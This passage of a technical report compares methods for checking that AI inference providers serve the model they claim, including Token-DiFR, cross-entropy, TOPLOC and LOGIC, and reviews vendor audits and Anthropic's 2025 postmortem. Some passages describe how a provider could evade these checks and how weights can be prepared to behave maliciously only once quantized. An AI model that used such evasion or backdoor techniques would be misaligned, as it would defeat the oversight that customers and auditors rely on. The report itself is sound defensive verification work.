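The shared seed explains part of this result. Let c be the claimed token and v the verifier's choice, with logits z and noise g. If the two sides have equal logits, a provider at temperature 1.1 claims c instead of v only when

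z_c + 1.1 g_c > z_v + 1.1 g_v

The score is (z_v + g_v) − (z_c + g_c), and rearranging the inequality gives

score < 0.1 × (g_c − g_v)

The noise values of two tokens rarely differ by more than a few units, so a mismatch caused by the temperature usually scores at most a few tenths. Mismatches caused by GPU differences between honest runs have no such limit. In the Qwen3-30B-A3B runs, the 99.9th percentile of the scores was 0.21 at temperature 1.1 and 4.02 for an honest run on an A100.

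The next table compares four measures on the same runs. The average score excludes tokens that the verifier's filters removed, and the third column gives the share of tokens removed.

| Qwen3-30B-A3B run | Exact matches | Average score | Filtered tokens | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, one H200 | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.01% | 0.27 |
| Honest, four H200s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.11% | 0.27 |
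| Honest, one A100 | 97% | 0.02 | 0.11% | 0.27 |
| Honest, four A100s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.12% | 0.27 |
| Honest, Hugging Face | 95% | 0.06 | 0.24% | 0.27 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.40% | 0.29 |
| 8-bit cache | 96% | 0.02 | 0.40% | 0.28 |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 | 1.14% | 0.30 |
| Wrong seed | 85% | 0.27 | 0.01% | 0.27 |

The run at the wrong temperature looks more honest than the honest A100 run when judged by exact matches and average score. Cross-entropy ranks the two correctly, at 0.27 in all five honest runs and 0.29 in the run at the higher temperature.

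Cross-entropy is probably steadier across hardware than Token-DiFR because rounding can push it up or down, and these changes largely cancel in the average. A Token-DiFR score can't be negative, so every mismatch in an honest run raises the average. But cross-entropy varies between single tokens with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so establishing a shift of 0.02 takes on the order of 10,000 tokens.

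The share of filtered tokens also separates the run with a changed temperature (0.40%) from the four honest vLLM runs (at most 0.12%). A higher temperature spreads the probability over more tokens, so the provider's filter probably keeps some tokens that the verifier's filter removes. The clipped average combines this signal with the ordinary scores, and the A100's noise hides it. Counting filtered tokens separately might help, although five honest runs are few for setting a threshold.

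Matching the hardware solved the problem more directly. When both sides used the reference H200 set-up, Token-DiFR detected the temperature change within a few thousand tokens. Widening the honest pool made detection harder, and once the pool included the Hugging Face runs, the 8-bit cache also became hard to detect. Karvonen and colleagues could not tell whether the model's expert routing or the inference software causes this variation.

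### The case for and against cross-entropy

Cross-entropy's main advantage is that the verifier needs only the tokens and its own logits. Many providers do not let customers set a seed or do not reveal how they sample, which limits Token-DiFR to temperature zero. Cross-entropy can still detect major sampling bugs, wrong temperatures and quantized models. On Llama 3.1 8B its average rose from about 0.51 in honest runs to 0.53 with an 8-bit cache, 0.56 with 4-bit weights and 0.62 at temperature 1.1.

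Without the seed, cross-entropy is less sensitive than Token-DiFR and needs about five to ten times as many tokens to detect some edits, including quantization. It can't detect a wrong seed at all (last row of the table above), because tokens drawn with another seed are equally probable on average.

Another weakness of cross-entropy is that it depends on the text. A correct list of consecutive numbers has a much lower cross-entropy than a correct list of random numbers, so a verifier who does not subtract the expected value could mistake a change in customers' prompts for a change in the model.

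The most serious objection to average cross-entropy is that a provider that knows about the check can bring the average back to its expected value while still running the wrong model. When Karvonen and colleagues simulated this on Llama 3.1 8B, with 4-bit weights and with an 8-bit cache, the detection accuracy of cross-entropy fell to near chance, while Token-DiFR kept its accuracy. Token-DiFR is harder to evade because a known seed leaves the provider almost no choice of tokens, whereas many different answers share the same average cross-entropy.

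This makes cross-entropy better suited to finding honest mistakes than to catching a determined cheat. It is still a useful second score when a seed is available, because the verifier already has the logits and, in the Qwen3-30B-A3B results, cross-entropy detected edits that the default Token-DiFR average missed.

### Two GPU vendors and five kinds of metric

The DiFR experiments used only NVIDIA GPUs. Fuadi and colleagues compared an NVIDIA A100 with an AMD MI210 on two dense models and two that route each token to a few experts. Weights, inputs and the PyTorch version were identical, the batch size was one, and repeated runs on the same GPU gave bit-identical results. The logit metrics come from a fixed text, and the last row comes from answers each GPU generated itself.

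| Metric | Jais 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits with identical bits | 9.3% | 9.5% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Mean squared logit error | 0.287 | 0.0053 | 0.0215 | 0.0152 |
| KL divergence | 0.0071 | 0.00022 | 0.00019 | 0.0017 |
| Same top five in the same order | 66.5% | 80.3% | 69.6% | 66.8% |
| Identical answers | 93.5% | 16.4% | 34.4% | 0.8% |

Which model reproduces best depends on the metric. Llama has the smallest logit error and the best top-5 agreement, but OLMoE has the lowest KL divergence. Jais has the largest logit error and KL divergence, but its answers are most often identical because they are short.

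Expert routing adds noise. OLMoE selected the same eight experts on both GPUs for 99.5% of tokens in the first layer, but for only 82–85% in the last three. Yet its KL divergence is slightly below that of Llama, which has no experts. Routing alone therefore doesn't make a model hard to verify, and it may not be the cause of Qwen3-30B-A3B's variability.

Fuadi and colleagues then switched the AMD run from bf16 to fp32 arithmetic and kept the NVIDIA run in bf16. The table shows how each metric changed. Lower is better in the first two columns and higher in the last two.

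| Model | Mean squared logit error | KL divergence | Ordered top-5 agreement | Identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 8B | −43% | −37% | +5.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −16% | −40% | +0.7 points | −7.8 points |
| OLMoE | +11% | −4% | −1.8 points | −0.8 points |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +17% | +21% | −2.9 points | +1.6 points |

In every row, at least one metric moves in the opposite direction from the others. For Llama, the probabilities moved 40% closer to the reference, while the number of identical answers fell from 21 to 11 out of 128. The number of identical answers is the least reliable of these measures, since the other three changes in that column come from only one or two answers each. The improvement for Jais would have been almost completely missed if bit equality were the only metric, because the share of identical logits rose only from 9.3% to 11.2%.

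More precise arithmetic does not always bring a verifier closer to an honest bf16 provider, because it rounds differently, so the verifier should use the provider's declared format. When both GPUs ran OLMoE in fp32, 98.4% of answers were identical and the KL divergence fell about a thousandfold. A specification that requires fp32 on both sides would therefore make checking much easier, but it would also raise running costs.

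Fuadi and colleagues tried to predict how Jais's logits differ between two vendors, which would let a verifier subtract the difference. They used a linear correction based on the last hidden state, but the best one increased the squared error on new prompts by 0.8%. At least for this kind of correction, the difference behaved like unpredictable rounding noise, so the threshold has to allow for it.

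### Quantized models close to the original

Nikolić and colleagues studied edited models instead of honest re-runs. They tested whether distance metrics that take little compute predict benchmark scores in 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric and the average score over several benchmarks. Spearman correlation compares rankings and runs from −1 to +1. In the table, "perplexity" means the quantized model's perplexity divided by the original's.

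| Metric | Qwen, all 28 | Qwen, closest 17 | Devstral, all 41 | Devstral, closest 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | −0.72 | 0.00 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
| Perplexity ratio | −0.68 | +0.09 | −0.87 | −0.25 |
| Top-1 agreement | +0.70 | −0.04 | +0.86 | +0.25 |

Across all versions, the three metrics predict quality about equally well, because heavily compressed models are both further from the original and worse. Among the versions closest to the original, none of the metrics predicts quality, and neither do 11 variants of them that use other texts, longer contexts or other ways of averaging.

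The correlation is zero partly because of how Nikolić and colleagues selected the closest versions. They set the cutoff at a KL divergence below which the correlation was not significant, and with only 16 or 17 models, even a correlation of 0.4 would not have been significant. They therefore repeated the analysis on versions that keep at least 99% of the original's score.

Their explanation separates the number of changed answers from the direction of the changes. If a quantized model and the original differ in correctness on V of N questions, and a share f of these differences are improvements, then

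new score = original score + V × (2f − 1) / N

With 100 questions, 10 differences and f = 0.5, the score does not change, even though the model gets a different set of questions right. KL divergence correlated with V (+0.94 for the closest Qwen versions and +0.55 for the closest Devstral versions) but had little relation to f. When two quantized versions disagreed on a programming problem, the one with the lower KL divergence was correct only 42–49% of the time.

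The closest quantized versions had KL divergences of up to 0.064 for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral, while honest runs on NVIDIA and AMD hardware differed by 0.0002 to 0.007. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, and the most careful quantizations may have divergences well below those upper limits. Still, it suggests that some quantized models would stand out from honest noise even when their benchmark scores are unchanged.

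### When an honest 4-bit model looks adversarial

All these distances depend on choosing the right reference. The 2026 workshop paper *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* applied Token-DiFR to a security problem in which the specification allows quantization. An attacker can prepare weights that match a clean model at full precision but behave maliciously once quantized. The paper tested whether Token-DiFR could find such models by comparing the served tokens with a trusted full-precision model.

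The tests covered three small base models, two 4-bit formats and three kinds of malicious behaviour: refusing harmless requests, inserting chosen content and writing insecure code. Token-DiFR wrongly flagged even the honest 4-bit models as adversarial, because it detects 4-bit weights within a few hundred tokens when the reference is bf16 but can't distinguish permitted quantization from unpermitted quantization.

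The remedy was to compare each served model with a clean baseline at the same precision. Quantization then affects both sides, so the remaining difference comes from the change in the weights. With this calibration, the test flagged every adversarial model and none of the clean ones. The verifier must know which 4-bit format the provider uses, because different formats round the same weights differently.

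## Checks on services in use

A customer who checks a commercial service often doesn't know its number format, prompt format or sampling code. In the controlled experiments, researchers chose these themselves and so knew which runs were honest. With a commercial service, a large distance shows that the service differs from the customer's reference, but the customer has to find out why by other means.

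### Five providers of Llama 3.1 8B

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues audited five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B through a public interface. They sent each company the same 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, where Token-DiFR needs no shared seed, and collected about 500,000 tokens per company. They then averaged the clipped Token-DiFR scores against a bf16 reference run.

To give the scores a scale, they first scored four configurations of their own: bf16, 8-bit weights, an 8-bit key-value cache and 4-bit weights.

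| Provider | Score | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | between bf16 and the 8-bit cache | advertised as close to bf16 |
| Silicon Flow | near 8-bit weights | advertised as 8-bit |
| Cerebras | higher than both | older chat template and system prompt |
| DeepInfra | higher than both | older chat template and system prompt |
| Hyperbolic | higher than both | none given |

A chat template is the text the software puts around a customer's messages to mark who is speaking. Karvonen and colleagues think the older template probably explains much of the divergence at Cerebras and DeepInfra, but they did not isolate its effect. They treat a high score as evidence of a different specification, not of a worse model.

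Chance is unlikely to explain the spread. In the earlier Llama experiments, scores for single tokens had a standard deviation of 0.21 with 4-bit weights and less in honest runs. An average over 500,000 independent tokens would have a standard error of at most 0.0003, compared with an average score of 0.04 for 4-bit weights. Tokens from the same answer are not independent, so the real error is somewhat larger.

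The cause of a discrepancy is much harder to establish than its size. In the same experiments, 8-bit weights and an 8-bit cache gave almost identical scores, with 99.9th percentiles of 1.03 and 1.11. A score near the 8-bit band is therefore consistent with Silicon Flow's advertisement, but also with other configurations. For Cerebras and DeepInfra, a verifier could score the same answers again with the older template in the reference prompt. If the scores fell into the bf16 band, the template would be enough to explain the discrepancy. An activation check would probably detect the wrong template too, since TOPLOC detected hidden instructions in the prompt, but none of the five providers sent activations.

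The audit also covers only requests at temperature zero. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a malicious provider could serve the full model for these requests and a degraded one for all others. They describe an alternative, the Rank-based Uniformity Test, which works at ordinary temperatures without a seed. For each prompt, the verifier takes one answer from the provider and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. It then checks whether the provider's answers across all prompts rank evenly among the local ones. However, the test's developers found that it could not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from unquantized ones.

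### Kimi K2 and its vendors

Moonshot AI develops Kimi K2, an open model that many other companies also serve. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), the company explains that performance varied between vendors and that customers had no easy way to check it. Its test compares tool calls, which are structured requests that a model sends to other software, for example to run a search. According to *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, in the documentation of the evaluation framework EvalScope, the test sends the official prompts to a vendor and compares the tool calls, and the reason each response ended, with those of Moonshot's own service.

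The test's two main statistics are the F1 score, which measures whether the vendor's model calls tools on the same prompts as the official service, and schema accuracy, which is the share of tool calls with a valid format. Some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity on these coarse statistics.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how far such statistics can fall when the weights are correct. An engineer ran the official weights on vLLM and compared the results with Moonshot's over about 4,000 requests. The last column is calculated from the other two.

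| Run | Tool calls | Valid tool calls | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | 1,286 | 1,286 | 100% |
| Moonshot's faster "Turbo" service | 1,301 | 1,301 | 100% |
| vLLM, first attempt | 248 | 218 | 88% |
| vLLM, after repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76% |

The repairs raised the number of valid calls more than fourfold but lowered schema accuracy, because the first attempt had made so few calls. A customer who looked only at schema accuracy would have preferred the broken version. The F1 score does not have this problem. It was 84% after the repairs and at most about 32% before them, given how few calls the first attempt made.

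The engineer found three faults:

- vLLM dropped a setting, so the prompt lacked the marker that tells the model to start its reply.
- It converted empty messages into a list, which the chat template then printed into the prompt as text.
- Its parser discarded tool calls whose identifiers differed slightly from the official format.

Most of the remaining errors occurred when the model called tools that were not included in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the tokens the model can generate.

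No one tested the distance metrics on these faults, so the following is inference. If the verifier built the prompt correctly from the customer's messages, the first two faults should have caused large distances in activations, logits and token scores. If it replayed the exact tokens that vLLM had given the model, it would have seen only honest noise. The parser fault occurred after generation, so no metric on activations, logits or raw tokens would have detected it. The Enforcer could cause a false alarm, because whenever it blocks the most likely token, Moonshot's own honest service would get a high Token-DiFR score against a reference without the Enforcer.

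In 2026, Moonshot released a broader test alongside its K2.6 model. The announcement, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, reports that wrong sampling settings caused many of the anomalies in benchmark scores since the release of K2 Thinking. Moonshot's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 (which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability) when the model reasons before answering. The new test checks whether a vendor enforces such settings, then runs benchmarks on images, mathematics, tool calls and programming. It includes long mathematical answers because they reveal cache bugs and quantization damage that don't show up in short answers. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot promises a public leaderboard of vendors, but the announcement gives scores only for Moonshot's own service.

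A wrong temperature would not change the activations for a given text, but cross-entropy would probably detect it, as it did in the DiFR experiments. Benchmarks, by contrast, can detect parser faults and other damage that customers would notice, but the results of Nikolić and colleagues suggest that a carefully quantized model could pass them.

In both the Llama and the Kimi comparisons, the discrepancies that were explained came largely from templates, parsers and settings. This doesn't show that deliberate substitution is rare, because a provider that substitutes a model has no reason to help anyone find the cause.

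### Anthropic's missing tokens

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. One was a bug that removed likely tokens, and another was a misconfiguration that sometimes gave high probabilities to unsuitable tokens. Anthropic attributes the Thai and Chinese characters in some English answers to the misconfiguration, while Karvonen and colleagues attribute them to the bug.

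The missing tokens came from a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens on TPUs, Google's AI chips. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, a compiler bug made the search return completely wrong results, which could leave out the most probable token. Anthropic had seen a similar symptom in December 2024, when parts of its software compared probabilities in bf16 and others in fp32, and so ranked different tokens as most probable. The workaround for that problem also hid the search bug until engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems that fitted the bug.

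The fault was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic's usual evaluations did not show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

The search bug acted after the model had computed its logits, so metrics on weights, activations or raw logits would not have detected it, but token scores probably would have. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 90% and the next has 5%. If the software drops the first and picks the second at temperature zero, the Token-DiFR score before clipping is ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.9, and cross-entropy is 3.0, compared with 0.1 for the first token. The verifier would have to score answers from the live service, because running the same prompts in a test environment could change the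 batch size and make the bug disappear.

The closest experiment is the simulated bug in which the sampler ignores the logits for 1% of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues tested two versions, one that picks between the two most likely tokens and one that picks among the top 32. Token-DiFR detected both on Llama 3.1 8B with modest numbers of tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, cross-entropy detected the 32-token version better than the default Token-DiFR average did. In that run, the verifier's sampling filters would have removed 0.94% of the provider's tokens, compared with at most 0.12% in the honest vLLM runs. Counting filtered tokens might therefore also have revealed the Thai and Chinese characters, although no one has tested this.

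The third fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. If the wrong servers changed the token scores, averaging over all traffic would have diluted the change 125-fold at first. The number of tokens needed to detect a shift in the average grows with the inverse square of the shift's size, so the verifier would have needed about 15,600 times as many tokens. Averaging by server or by customer would have worked better, since a customer's later requests tended to go to the same wrong server.

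All of these checks compare tokens with a reference, which requires the model's weights. For a closed model, only the developer or someone it trusts with the weights can run them.

### TOPLOC in distributed training

Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on volunteers' computers, uses TOPLOC to check the work those computers do. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. Volunteers' machines generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, and a trusted cluster used those answers to update the weights.

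Each machine sent TOPLOC fingerprints of the last hidden state for every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by about 1%. Trusted validators re-ran randomly selected submissions, usually within a minute. If a submission failed, its machine was penalised and expelled, so a false alarm would have punished an honest volunteer.

The description gives no numerical limits for the TOPLOC comparison. Ong and colleagues' published software returns the number of matching exponents and the mean and median mantissa differences, and the user decides whether the match is close enough. In one example in its documentation, every activation is 1% too large, yet all the exponents match and the mean mantissa differences are between 1 and 2 steps, well within the limit of 10 from the TOPLOC experiments.

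INTELLECT-2 added checks on the tokens because a volunteer could generate answers with a small model and then run the correct model over them to get valid fingerprints. The probabilities that the correct model assigns to honestly sampled tokens cluster near 1. Validators look for a second cluster near 0, which appears when a smaller model generated the text. Jaghouar and colleagues give no numerical threshold for this check either.

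One check requires an answer either to reach the maximum length or to end with a stop token to which the correct model gives a probability above 10%. This rule can reject honest work even without numerical noise. If the stop token has a probability of 5% at some point, an honest machine sampling at temperature 1 will stop there 5% of the time and fail the check. How often honest work is rejected depends on how often the model reaches such points.

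Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) announced a second version of TOPLOC for a project that generated reasoning data with DeepSeek-R1. The company acknowledged that the first version could not detect changes in sampling. The new version regenerates the random numbers used for sampling, much as Token-DiFR does. It also handles models split across several machines. Prime Intellect treats every machine as honest if the final result passes. Otherwise, the verifier replays the stages to find the first faulty one. The company says the sampling check has a quantifiable margin of error but gives no figure.

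### LOGIC's test on log-probabilities

Inference.net runs a network of up to 10,000 GPUs that anyone can join. Singh (2025), in *LOGIC*, describes the company's method for checking them:

1. For each token it generates, the GPU's operator reports the log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens, rounded to 0.001. With k = 20 and compression, this takes 25–31 bytes per token.
2. The verifier picks some positions at random, 10 by default, and recomputes their log-probabilities.
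3. At each position, it keeps only the tokens on both lists.
4. It pools the operator's values from all positions into one set and its own values into another.
5. It compares the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and accepts the operator if the p-value is at least 0.95.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 40% of the operator's values lie below −5 but only 35% of the verifier's do, the gap at −5 is 0.05. The test computes a p-value from the largest gap and the sample sizes, and the p-value is close to 1 when the gap is very small.

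The company tested the method with 10,000 prompts on Llama 3.2 3B, using k = 10 and 40 positions. The table adds the gap that each p-value implies if all ten tokens were on both lists at each position, which gives 400 values per set.

| Operator | Reported p-value | Implied largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model on an H100 or RTX 4090 | above 0.999 | below 0.026 |
| Limit for acceptance | 0.95 | 0.037 |
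| 8-bit version of the model | about 0.150 | 0.080 |
| 1-billion-parameter model | about 0.006 | 0.12 |

The result is encouraging because the typical gap for the 8-bit model is about three times the largest gap in an honest check. Singh reports complete separation between honest and dishonest operators but doesn't give the number of honest checks or a false-alarm rate.

Honest operators pass the 0.95 threshold because both sides compute log-probabilities for the same tokens at the same positions, so their values are nearly equal. If the two sets were independent samples from the same distribution, the p-value would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 95% of honest operators would fail. Here the p-value is only a measure of the gap between the two sets, and it also depends on the number of positions. With 160 positions instead of 40, the same threshold would allow a gap of only 0.018. With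 the default of 10, it would allow about 0.07, close to the typical gap for the 8-bit model. A verifier who changes the number of positions should therefore set a new threshold from honest runs.

Pooling also discards which token each value belongs to. Suppose the verifier's log-probabilities are −0.5 for token A and −1.5 for token B, and the operator's are the reverse. The most likely token differs, but both sets contain the same two values, so the gap is zero. Comparing the values token by token would reveal the swap. Singh also tracks the correlation between paired log-probabilities, which would reveal it too, but the stated acceptance rule uses only the p-value.

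According to the INTELLECT-2 account, TOPLOC's fingerprints covered the generated tokens as well as the prompt. This contradicts Singh's claim that TOPLOC checks only the processing of the prompt, which would let an operator generate the answer with a cheaper model. However, neither LOGIC nor the first version of TOPLOC detects an operator who writes the answer with a cheap model and then runs the correct model over it. LOGIC would therefore also need a check on the tokens like the one in INTELLECT-2.

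Jaghouar and colleagues also found vLLM's log-probabilities too numerically unstable to use in training, so they recomputed them on their own cluster. LOGIC can tolerate more noise than training because it compares distributions, but its published tests cover only two types of GPU.

### Measuring false alarms in the field

None of these descriptions of TOPLOC and LOGIC gives a false positive rate from live operation, and a log of rejections would not be enough to calculate one. If a network rejects 500 of 100,000 submissions, all 500 could be dishonest, or all could be honest work from an unusual combination of hardware and software, so the false positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.5%.

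A network could measure its false-alarm rate by running the correct model on its own machines without telling the validators which ones they are. If 3,000 independent submissions from these machines all passed, the false-alarm rate would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The machines would have to cover the hardware and software that real participants use. The network could measure missed detections in the same way by having some of its machines run an 8-bit model or use a slightly wrong temperature.
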